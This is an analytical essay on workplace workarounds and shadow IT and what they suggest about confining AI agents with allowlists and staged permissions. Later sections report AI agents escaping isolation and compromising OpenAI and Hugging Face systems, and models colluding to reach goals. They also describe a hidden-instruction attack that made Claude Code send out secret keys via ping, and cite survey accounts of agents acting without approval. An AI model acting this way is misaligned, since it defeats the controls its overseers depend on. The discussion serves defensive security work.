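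Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used to keep hand-written lists of approved commands. Its platform manager found them tedious to maintain, and the lists blocked commands that chained several steps. The company now uses auto mode by default for all 550 employees, but the manager configured it not to approve messages to other people. Nuro's engineers also forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it.

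At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, about 10 percent of sessions included a block. One engineer there turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. This is a sensible use of attention if such sessions are rare enough that the engineer keeps reading every prompt.

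## Workarounds and shadow IT

When a rule blocks an employee's work, the employee can request an exception, give up the task or find another way to do it. An exception log includes only the requests, so it may be short because the rules fit the work well or because people have stopped asking.

A workaround is a way of getting a job done that departs from the approved procedure, such as borrowing a colleague's login. Shadow IT is software, devices or services that people use for work without the organization's approval, and often without its knowledge. *Who is the IT Department Anyway* (Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) divides shadow IT into four types: unapproved cloud services, programs that employees install themselves, tools they build themselves (which can include a spreadsheet), and devices they buy themselves.

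Neither "workaround" nor "shadow IT" implies sabotage or carelessness. Suppose a nurse gives a patient a drug without scanning its barcode. The nurse may have forgotten, may want to harm the patient, or may have a patient in pain and a scanner with a dead battery. Only the last case is a workaround, but the hospital's log will contain the same gap in all three. Claude Code offers a setting that turns off permission checks, so a user who starts a session with the checks off is not working around anything unless an employer forbids it.

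### How much effort people will give

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the personal burdens of complying, including burdens they only expected, against what they would gain. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a point, then comply less. The effort people will make before reaching that point is their compliance budget.

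People will put up with only so much security work, and every restriction adds to it. Suppose an accounts clerk will tolerate 15 minutes a day, and existing rules already take 12. A new five-minute approval form raises the total to 17. The clerk may fill in the form, because a manager checks it, but stop using the encrypted memory stick, because nobody checks that. The company would see full compliance with the new rule without noticing that the clerk had stopped following an old one.

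Seventeen interviews can show how some employees reason, but they cannot measure anyone's compliance budget, which surely varies with the day's deadlines. A company could test the theory's prediction that adding a restriction lowers compliance with rules that haven't changed. The theory also gives the company a reason to drop its least useful rules before adding another.

### Security that staff devise themselves

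People who stop following a security rule may still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in the US and UK. All 118 knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. When employees thought they could not follow the official policy, some devised their own protections, which Kirlappos and colleagues call shadow security.

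One employee carried files on an unencrypted memory stick because that was quicker than following the policy. The employee deleted the files afterward to protect them, but that wouldn't have helped if the employee had lost the stick on the way. Another 37 participants wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used and took some care over where they kept the paper.

Most of the causes involved time and access. Security slowed the main work of 47 participants and blocked that of 53, and 43 said they had turned to unofficial practices when blocked. Slow IT support or access setup had led 38 to make their own arrangements. Thirteen of them described people using colleagues' accounts. In one team, a new member waited about four months for access and got it when he was about to leave.

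Line managers often allowed these practices because the company judged them, too, on their teams' output. Twenty-nine participants said their managers decided who could see which data, but the three managers in the study had received no security training.

Eight participants said that nobody acted on the security problems they reported. This weakens the classic argument for allowlists, which is that people soon notice a mistaken block. They may well notice it, but they have little reason to complain once they have found a workaround. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a lack of complaints does not show that a control is working.

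The participants volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. The interviewers also didn't press anyone to admit breaking rules, so the counts probably miss some cases. Kirlappos and colleagues accept that a rigid technical control can prevent shadow security, but they expect it to cause resentment, which could make employees less willing to follow other rules.

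### Nurses and barcodes

Some of the best evidence about workarounds comes from hospitals, where researchers have watched staff use a safety check rather than relying only on their accounts of it. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's package. Software compares both with the prescription and alerts the nurse if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong. The nurse can then correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason.

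Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied this process at five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the system, took part in a formal analysis of how it could fail and examined a month of override records. They found 15 types of workaround, none of them malicious, in which nurses skipped steps, did them in the wrong order or added unauthorized ones. They also identified 31 probable causes.

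Many of the workarounds had mundane causes. Batteries died, the wireless connection dropped, and computer carts were too big for patients' rooms. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan them. The pharmacy sent two 20-milligram tablets when the software would accept only the barcode of a 40-milligram one.

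A few workarounds came from too much trust in the technology. Some nurses stopped reading drug labels because they expected the scanner to catch any mistake. This is closer to carelessness than the dead-battery case, and it shows that people can stop doing one check because they rely on another, even though no one decided to remove it.

In a month of records from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of about 308,000 drug administrations and 4.2 percent of about 142,000 patient checks. For more than three-quarters of the drug overrides, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan. A missing or unreadable wristband explained about 60 percent of the patient overrides. In only four overrides did the nurse record, in effect, that there was no need to scan, though few people would enter that reason.

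These rates do not measure how common workarounds were. The system permits and records overrides, but some workarounds leave a record that looks normal. For instance, some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes away from the patients. Scanning a copy looks the same in the log as scanning the wristband, but it does not confirm who is in the bed.

Direct observation gives a much higher figure. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, had observers accompany nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses did not know exactly what the observers were recording. They used at least one workaround in about 63 percent of 5,793 drug administrations to 1,230 patients (the paper's summary gives 66 percent). The odds of a medication error were about three times as high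 when they used a workaround.

That comparison doesn't prove that the workarounds caused the errors, because overworked nurses may be more prone to both. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues used the same data to look for causes of the workarounds in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020). The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with at least six patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer. They were 3.6 times as high in the evening round as in the early morning. The nurse's work experience made no significant difference. Repeating the rule about scanning is unlikely to solve this problem in a hospital with too few nurses.

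Despite the workarounds, the checks seem to have prevented many mistakes. At the four hospitals that gave Koppel and colleagues override records, staff apparently responded to 23,828 alerts in one year by changing the drug or the patient instead of overriding, which is nearly four for every 1,000 scans. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) compared units of an academic hospital before and after they adopted barcode checks. Errors other than timing errors fell from 11.5 to 6.8 percent of administrations, and the potentially harmful ones among them fell from 3.1 to 1.6 percent. The checks were part of an electronic medication record, which may explain some of the improvement.

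A check can be worth having even if people often evade it. Suppose nurses make ten errors per 1,000 doses without the check and two with it, and they evade it half the time. If evading it merely restores the old error rate, the average is six per 1,000. The check would increase errors overall only if the error rate during workarounds exceeded 18 per 1,000, which is possible if a workaround leaves a false record that other staff rely on.

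Hospitals also learned from the workarounds. One hospital group replaced the batteries in all its machines, and manufacturers changed some hardware and software in response to the findings. Changes to the systems and hospital policy reduced several workarounds. Koppel and colleagues add that some former workarounds may have gone uncounted because hospitals had adopted them as best practice. But new equipment has not removed the problem. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a later review of interview and observation studies, still lists interruptions, missing barcodes and a poor fit with clinical work.

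### Why employees avoid the IT department

Van Acken and colleagues studied a fairly permissive company, a professional services firm in the Netherlands with more than 5,000 employees, most of whom work on client projects. Employees could install software from outside the company's app store if they typed in a reason. The company regularly checked the software in use against a blocklist and emailed people who broke the rules.

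The researchers analyzed survey answers from 450 employees and interviewed 32. Employees across departments and ranks used all types of shadow IT, and up to 63 percent of respondents reported using a particular type for a particular purpose. Private devices and personal email were less common, and 76 percent reported using neither.

In the interviews, ten people said they needed a function that the approved tools lacked, and eight said they were used to a particular program. Five described getting around an obstacle to finish a task, and four said a client's project required the software. When a client wants files sent through an unapproved service, the employee has to choose between the client's wishes and the employer's rules.

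Employees could request approval through an online service desk, which checked things like the license and the vendor, but they rarely did. One said that asking the IT department meant entering "a negotiation you need to win", because a refusal could make the client's project impossible. For this employee, asking was riskier than installing the program and justifying it afterward. Faster reviews would not change that unless the department was also likely to approve the program or offer a usable alternative.

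Ignorance only partly explains the use of unapproved tools. Seventeen of the 32 interviewees did not know the company's policy on shadow IT, but 23 named data leaks as a risk. Several understood the dangers but still justified their own use of unapproved tools, and two realized during the interview that this broke the company's rules. Van Acken and colleagues call this an awareness-action gap. They identified ten mindsets behind it, four cautious and six tolerant of risk, and found that people combined them.

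One cautious mindset was to transfer the risk to someone else. Employees on long projects might work on a laptop that the client supplies, using the client's licenses and following its rules. Their own firm then has less shadow IT to worry about, but the client takes on the risk.

Van Acken and colleagues suggest that training and discussions of risk can help close the gap. Discussion may help more than training, since most interviewees had already taken courses or could name the main danger without one. The study doesn't cover the IT department's view of the problem, because nobody from that department was interviewed. The interviewees were also volunteers, so the study may have missed the people who break rules most often.

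Management practices can also encourage or discourage shadow IT. *Dealing Effectively with Shadow IT by Managing Both Cybersecurity and User Needs* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2024) identifies four typical practices for managing security and employees' needs that can have these effects. It gives IT leaders ten recommendations intended to both reduce the threats and improve employees' experience. On this view, a company that only searches for unapproved software neglects the needs that lead employees to use it.

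### How many people use unapproved AI

Generative AI has made shadow IT much easier, because anyone with a web browser can use a free chatbot. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents software for finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide. The survey found that 58 percent of employees regularly used AI for work. Forty-four percent admitted using it in ways that broke their organization's policies, and 61 percent had avoided revealing their use of it.

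Companies with something to sell have published many other figures, which disagree widely:

- Up to a third of employees used AI without oversight from the IT department, according to a Lenovo survey of 6,000 people at large organizations, described in HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.
- Half of UK technology workers used unapproved AI tools every week, according to the staffing company SThree, whose survey TechRound reports.
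- Fifty-nine percent of 1,003 US workers used AI tools that their employer had not approved, according to a 2025 survey by Cyber News, reported by MarketingProfs.
- Seventy-six percent of 1,020 workers used AI tools they had found themselves, according to the career platform Resume Now, whose May 2026 survey appears in HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the spread. A tool that someone found on their own is not necessarily forbidden, and 41 percent of workers in the Resume Now survey said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance. The samples differ too, and a company that sells security or management software benefits from alarming results. These surveys are good evidence that unapproved use is common, but they cannot show whether it is rising or how it differs between kinds of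 employer.

It is also unclear who has to approve a tool before it stops being shadow IT. In the Cyber News survey, 57 percent of those using unapproved tools said their direct manager knew about it and supported it, and executives and senior managers were the most likely to use such tools. As in the company that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, the people responsible for enforcing the rule locally often supported those who broke it.

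Unapproved AI use also occurs in essential services. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, cites Australian evidence that employees routinely share sensitive data with public AI tools. Typical uses include drafting documents, reviewing code, analyzing data and supporting operational decisions. Some of the AI arrives when a vendor adds an AI feature to software the organization has already approved. An allowlist that trusts the vendor would let the feature through without anyone having decided to permit it.

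None of these figures covers agents separately. An unapproved agent may be more dangerous than an unapproved chatbot because it can act on data as well as store it, a point Thomson Reuters makes about AI in general.

### Bans and approved alternatives

*Detecting Shadow AI* reports that Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI in 2023 because some of them had put confidential source code into a public chatbot. A ban like this probably stops some people, but it gives others a reason to hide their use. An employer who sees less use afterward cannot easily tell how much has stopped and how much is hidden.

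*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a small interview study, examines how blind and low-vision software professionals use generative AI. Of the eight participants whose employers prohibited it, five said they used it anyway. For some of them, AI made up for software that was slow or awkward to use without sight, so a ban burdened them more than their colleagues. Eight people with an unusually strong reason to use AI cannot show how most employees respond to a ban, but their accounts show that a uniform rule can place very unequal demands on people's compliance budgets.

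Providing an approved tool is the obvious remedy where the official process is the obstacle, as it often is in government. According to Thomson Reuters, government software procurement can be lengthy, while consumer AI tools are available immediately. But the approved tool also has to meet employees' needs. The Journal of Accountancy, describing what appears to be the Cyber News survey, reports that 52 percent of employees had approved AI tools at work, while only 33 percent said the tools fully met their needs.

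Many people use both public AI tools and tools from their employer. In the survey of 48,000 people, 70 percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer. If both figures refer to the same group of AI users, at least 12 percent of that group used both. According to Fortune (2025), an MIT study found that 40 percent of companies had bought subscriptions to AI models, while employees in over 90 percent regularly used personal AI tools for work. At least 30 percent of companies must therefore have had both, so buying a subscription does not end personal use. It may still reduce it, since the 90 percent figure includes companies regardless of how many of their employees use personal tools.

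Employees also work around AI that their employer wants them to use. In a survey of 3,750 executives and employees by WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, more than half of the workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand (Fortune, 2026). WalkMe publishes an annual report on how companies adopt technology, so it has an interest in finding that adoption is difficult. But the result fits older evidence that people choose whatever seems to get the job done without too much trouble.

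All these surveys asked people about their behavior only once, so they cannot separate the effect of an approved tool from other differences between employers. A company could learn more by giving the tool to half its departments first, then comparing how much traffic each half sends to unapproved services. It would have to start measuring before introducing the tool, and the comparison would miss anything employees did on their own phones.

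### When unapproved tools help and when they harm

Employees at the Dutch firm built calculators, forecasting models and tracking spreadsheets because no standard tool did what they needed. An IT department that finds ten versions of the same spreadsheet learns which tool to supply next. The MIT study goes further, claiming that unapproved AI often gives a better return than official AI projects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the official projects, because their failures remain in the accounts, while nobody records a failure when an employee tries a chatbot, finds it useless and stops.

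Shadow IT can also be expensive. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 IBM study in which one organization in five had suffered a breach because of shadow AI. Organizations with a lot of it paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. IBM sells security services, so it has an interest in the result. Organizations with a lot of shadow AI may also have weaker security in general, so unapproved AI may not explain the whole difference. Samsung's source code leak is a clearer case, since employees uploaded the code themselves.

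Whether a company should permit an unapproved tool therefore depends on what the tool does and what data it receives. People can usually keep using a spreadsheet that stays on a company laptop until someone reviews it. But a public chatbot that receives customer records needs a review before anyone uses it, because nobody can be sure of getting the records back.

To make that distinction, the company has to know which tools employees use, and employees will tell it only if they can do so without losing those tools. One participant in the study of blind and low-vision professionals worked for a company that allowed selected AI models. The participant benefited greatly from them but kept descriptions of the work "quite generic" for fear that details would lead to new restrictions.

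## Whether the office experience carries over to AI agents

What nurses, clerks and programmers did when a rule got in their way suggests a prediction about confined agents:

1. People notice a false block at once, but they rarely see the harm that a rule prevents.
2. Users who find an agent too restricted can switch to a less restricted one.
3. The people who grant exceptions bear little of the risk.
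4. The list of permitted actions therefore widens, or the work moves to agents the list does not cover.
5. Strict confinement may then end up less safe than a looser rule that people keep.

Most of the evidence for this argument comes from people. An agent's users and managers are also people, but the agent is not an employee, so some steps of the argument may hold for agents and others may fail.

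### What people can see

A nurse knows immediately when a scanner rejects a wristband, but a company sees much less of the harm its rules prevent. A blocked fraudulent invoice can look the same as a blocked honest one until someone investigates.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, found an extreme case of this. One of three layers of control, a ban on dangerous combinations of permissions, made no measurable difference while the other two were working, so a manager who looked only at ordinary traffic would have removed it as useless. But when Noyan removed the main layer, the ban cut the risk-weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent.

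The harm a rule prevents is easier to measure for agents than for employees, though. A company can run a copy of its agent through hundreds of staged attacks, with and without the rule, as Muruaga did, but few companies would test an employee that way.

False blocks, however, can be harder to notice. An agent may build a substitute for a blocked tool and finish the job, so the user sees only that it took longer or cost more. The claim about visibility therefore fits a programmer watching a coding agent better than it fits an invoice agent that runs overnight. In the invoice case, an unpaid supplier may be the first to notice a false block.

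### A second agent on the same laptop

Anyone who runs agents on a work computer can easily switch to another agent. Riley (2026) reports in *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* that Microsoft's discovery tools can now detect 60 types of agent on employees' machines, including Claude Code and Codex. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security vendor ThreatLocker, speaks of "shadow IT agents" in Alspach's *ThreatLocker CEO On Launch Of New AI Agent Controls* (2026). Both companies sell protection against such agents, and a count of types does not show how many people use them or why. Still, given the surveys of unapproved AI, many people would probably switch if their approved agent kept stopping.

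Switching is harder when an agent is useful mainly because it has access that the company controls. A clerk who dislikes the invoice agent's limits can't ask a personal chatbot to pay the supplier, because the chatbot can't reach the company's bank account. The clerk could give the chatbot a borrowed login, as employees have done for each other, but that is a much bigger step than opening another program. The claim about switching is fairly well supported for coding and writing assistants, but weak for agents that work inside a company's own systems.

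### Who answers for an exception

In the multinational that Kirlappos and colleagues studied, line managers tolerated insecure practices partly because the company judged them on their teams' output. People who grant exceptions to AI agents may or may not have similar incentives. A programmer who approves a command on a personal laptop may lose their own work, while a sales manager who lets an agent read the customer database mostly puts the customers at risk.

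Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, argues in Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) that the business leader who approved an agent's use should be responsible for the outcome. Nandakumara says the security department ends up responsible when a company names nobody else. Financial regulators in the UK and Australia expect firms to name a person accountable for what their AI does.

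Contracts can shift the risk too. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, disclaimed liability for the system in its terms of service. Utah's later contract with another company, Nolla Health, forbids Nolla's terms from limiting its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

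The claim that approvers bear little risk is therefore often true, but companies and governments can change that. For agents, the claim rests mostly on opinion and examples like these. A company could test it by charging the cost of agents' mistakes to the departments that approved the exceptions, then checking whether those departments approve fewer.

### How much freedom organizations give agents

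In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers that Zorz reported in October 2026, 70 percent said their AI now decides and acts on its own in cases where, a year before, a person would have had to sign off first. Roughly three in ten organizations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system without anyone checking its work.

The same survey suggests that oversight has not kept up. Eighty-four percent of respondents said they knew how their AI systems access data, but only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent takes. Sixty-two percent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Three in four had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported an agent connecting to a system without approval, and similar shares reported an agent reaching data it should not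 have seen and an agent starting an action that nobody had approved.

These answers show that permissions have widened, but not that false blocks were the cause. Models also became more capable during the year, which is a good reason to let them do more. Most of these organizations may never have had a strict list. When the survey asked respondents for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common answer. Nandakumara blames friction, saying that companies plan to lock an agent down once they understand it better but rarely reach that point.

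If that is right, the usual problem with agents is that nobody writes the list, whereas the Norwegian hospital wrote rules and then constantly made exceptions to them. The standing rules in Claude Code, many of which permit almost any command, are still the clearest sign of an agent's list widening under pressure.

### Where agents differ from employees

An agent has no compliance budget, so being blocked fifty times in a day does not make it resentful or careless about other rules. But its users are still impatient, and developers train agents to finish tasks, which can produce the same behavior as impatience. Riley reports that Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, argues that some models will reach a goal in ways nobody intended, including by colluding with other agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, describes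 a case in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past their isolation through shared infrastructure. The agents then compromised systems at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which goes well beyond what office workers usually do to get around an allowlist.

Software can review an agent's requests without getting tired, and Anthropic's classifier caught far more planted commands than paid testers did. But copies of one classifier tend to make the same mistakes, unlike a group of human reviewers. An attacker who finds a request that the classifier wrongly approves can use it wherever that classifier is used.

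Agents also act faster than employees. Suppose a clerk at the company whose 200 agents take 60,000 actions a day approves a bad exception that applies to one action in a thousand. The agents will use it about 60 times before anyone reviews it the next morning. Employees would probably take weeks to hear about a loophole and use it that often.

Finally, a model update can change an agent's behavior overnight, while an employee's habits change slowly. Noyan notes that an update can also make an automated reviewer stricter or more lenient without the company knowing, if the company relies on an outside provider's model to grant permissions. A company can avoid this by running its own small model and leaving it unchanged.

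### Permissions computed from the task

An employee's permissions usually cover the whole job, because nobody has time to issue new ones for every task. An agent receives its task as text, so software can read it and grant only the permissions the task seems to need. If this worked well enough, a company could restrict its agents tightly without interrupting their users often.

Noyan's study tests the idea on 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company. Each request has a label giving the fewest permissions it needs, out of 15 such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. The agent receives a permission only if it passes three checks:

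- The department's fixed ceiling includes it.
- A classifier predicts from the request that the task needs it.
- It does not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading a database and sending requests to outside websites.

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the requests and tested the system on the other 100. Each permission counts for 1, 2 or 3 points depending on its risk, so an agent with all 15 has a score of 31. The department ceilings alone removed 27.9 percent of that score on average, and the ceilings and classifier together removed 84.4 percent. The classifier trains in about 14 minutes and was about as accurate overall as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model.

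However, 23 percent of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided before the experiment that a system fit for real use should leave fewer than 10 percent of tasks without a permission they needed and have an average precision (the share of granted permissions that were needed) of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. The strictest had a precision of 0.94 but left 27 percent of tasks short. Haiku's most lenient setting left 10 percent short, but its precision fell to 0.70.

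Noyan calculated that letting a fixed allowlist decide about outside email would raise precision from 0.915 to 0.940 and reduce the share of tasks left short from 21 to 18 percent. Noyan blames much of the remaining error on permissions that are too broad. The permission "read a database" covers both a product catalog and the payroll, so no classifier can grant access to one without the other. A precedent rule that matches actions by tool has the same problem.

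The method would probably work less well in an office than the results suggest. No agent carried out the tasks, so the study could not show what happens when a task turns out to need something its description did not mention. Tool Filter, which also chose an agent's tools from the request, did very badly on such tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an agent's permissions have to change as its task develops, and treats reliably translating ordinary language into enforceable rules as an unsolved problem. An attacker who can alter the task description can also get the classifier to grant the agent too much access.

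### When a stricter rule protects less

Strict confinement is less safe overall than a looser rule only if enough work moves to unprotected agents. Suppose a strict rule prevents a share *s* of the harm in the work it covers, and a looser rule prevents a smaller share *l* but everyone keeps using it. If a fraction *m* of the work moves from the strict rule to agents with no protection, and all work is equally risky, the strict rule prevents *s*(1 − *m*) of the total harm. This is less than *l* when *m* is greater than 1 − *l*/*s*.

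With invented figures of 95 percent for the strict rule and 70 percent for the looser one, more than 26 percent of the work would have to move. If the work that moves is twice as risky as average, 13 percent is enough. That higher risk is plausible because unfamiliar work is the first to move under a precedent rule.

Noyan's results give a case where the stricter rule should win easily. Suppose users took all of the 23 percent of tasks that were short of a permission to an agent with every permission. The strict system would still remove about 65 percent of the risk score across all tasks, against 27.9 percent for the department ceilings. Users would have to move two-thirds of all their tasks before the ceilings alone did better. (The score measures what an agent could misuse, not how often it does.)

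Palumbo and colleagues tested two sets of rules on AgentDojo, and their results suggest the opposite. The looser set stopped nearly as many attacks as the stricter one and let the agent finish almost twice as many tasks. When protection is that similar, the stricter set is the worse choice if even a few users leave because of it.

The warning about strict confinement is therefore right only in some cases. It applies best to a rule that adds little protection and blocks a lot of work for people who can easily use something else. It applies least to an invoice agent with one job, the sort of stable workload for which NIST's handbook recommends closed lists. Nobody has yet followed one group of agent users under a strict rule and another under a looser one and counted the harm in both, including harm from unapproved agents.

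### Limits outside the model

Marc Brooker, who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, thinks companies should accept firm limits. In *Agent Safety is a Box* (January 2026), Brooker called for a "strong, deterministic, exact" layer of control outside the agent that determines which tools it can call and what it can do with them. Brooker grants that training and careful prompting raise success rates and lower costs, but thinks they are not enough for safety, because people use agents for their flexibility and it is hard to guarantee what a flexible system will do by constraining how it thinks.

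In Brooker's example, an agent that handles refunds runs in an isolated environment with a single gateway to the outside. The gateway allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price. The company can then work out the most it could lose to refunds, whatever instructions an attacker slips in.

This rule is firm but much looser than confinement to precedent, since it permits a refund to a customer the agent has never dealt with. Such a limit rarely stops legitimate work, so it gives users little reason to leave. But the gateway's protection depends on its rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code in which hidden instructions made the agent read secret keys and send them out with "ping", a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but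 not for ping.

ThreatLocker, which sells application allowlisting, released a default-deny product for agents in October 2026. An administrator can block an agent such as Claude from every file not on a list of exceptions. The software first records what the agent does during a learning period, so the resulting restrictions can come close to confining it to previously observed behavior. They also apply when the agent uses other programs. If Claude opens Excel, Excel can read only the files that Claude may read, even if Excel is otherwise allowed to open more. This closes a gap in ordinary allowlists, which control each program separately.

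Jenkins argues for the product on the grounds that nobody can recognize every threat: "Just look for what you need. And everything else, therefore, is bad." This is a reasonable default for software, but it is wrong about what agents do, because much of what a list leaves out is useful work. Jenkins also says companies should be able to use AI "without any negativity", but the interview includes no measurements of false blocks.

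Microsoft's approach is instead to give an agent reasonable access and reduce it if the agent's behavior becomes worrying. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presents the controls as part of products Microsoft sells to businesses. Each agent's risk score rises when its behavior drifts from what its user or organization intended. As the score rises, the agent first loses the ability to change data but can still read it. Next, a person may have to approve its more consequential actions, and at the highest scores the system isolates or stops it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Details Controls to Restrict AI Agents During Tasks* (2026) adds that an agent's access also depends on its current assignment and can never exceed that of the employee it works for. Riley quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as writing that the most trustworthy system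 will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least".

A partial restriction disrupts work less than a full block when the agent can still do something useful with its remaining access. Read-only access may let a research agent finish most of a report, but it would stop an invoice agent from paying anyone. Earlier detectors of unusual behavior raised many false alarms over harmless work. If the score that triggers restrictions did the same, it would restrict agents just when their tasks became unfamiliar. Some single actions, such as deleting a drive, also do their harm before the score has time to rise.

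### Widening in stages

A company can also start with a strict rule and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medical AI. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a state-authorized pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin.

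ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. In the first, two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterward, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

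Utah relaxes the review as the pilot advances, but the list of treatments does not grow. The contract also forbids Nolla to use its exemption for any service outside the approved proposal, and every party has to sign any change to that proposal. These terms protect against the gradual widening one would expect from the office experience, at least within one pilot. The wider program is growing, however. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

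Nolla's stages should catch common mistakes but may miss rare harms. If physicians would agree with only 90 percent of the AI's prescriptions overall, the chance of reaching 95 percent agreement in 100 cases is about 6 percent. But if the AI seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, there would be a 90 percent chance that none of the first 500 patients was seriously harmed and the pilot moved on. To show that the rate is below one in 5,000, Nolla would need about 15,000 patients without a serious harm.

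Utah's earlier pilot shows what a state learns first from a staged scheme. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, and physicians were to check its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterward for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months in, the state had received no reports of serious incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. In April, the state's medical licensing board called for the program's immediate suspension, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

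Human Progress quotes a summary of the first results that includes a rare measurement of false blocks. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97 percent of those recommendations. It referred the other 28 percent to a physician, and reviewers considered 31 percent of these referrals too cautious. The AI therefore held up about 9 percent of all cases needlessly, while both physicians rejected its recommendation in about 2 percent. Requiring only one of the two physicians to agree is a generous standard, but figures like these would let the state relax the rule only where it is too strict.

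Learning from rare harms takes far more cases than one small pilot can supply, so companies with similar agents would have to pool their records. The scheme also has to track what happens to patients, because two physicians who read the same questionnaire can agree with the AI and all be wrong, and a patient who has a bad reaction may just stop using the app. Near misses are more common than injuries and can give earlier warning. Doctronic already grades its disagreements with physicians by medical risk. Reviewers could also check a larger share of the riskiest cases than the uniform 10 percent.

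The scheme must also be able to tighten again. If a serious event occurs in the last stage, physicians should go back to approving prescriptions in advance until someone finds the cause. Changing the model should restart at least part of the count.

Even a good scheme will miss some rare harms, so the fixed list has to limit how bad they can be. Nolla chose acne partly because its treatment is low risk. The invoice company could also limit its risk by gradually reducing review of its agent's payments to new suppliers while keeping those payments under fixed caps of $2,000 each and $10,000 a week in total. A kind of fraud the company had never seen could then cost it at most $10,000 a week through new suppliers until someone noticed.
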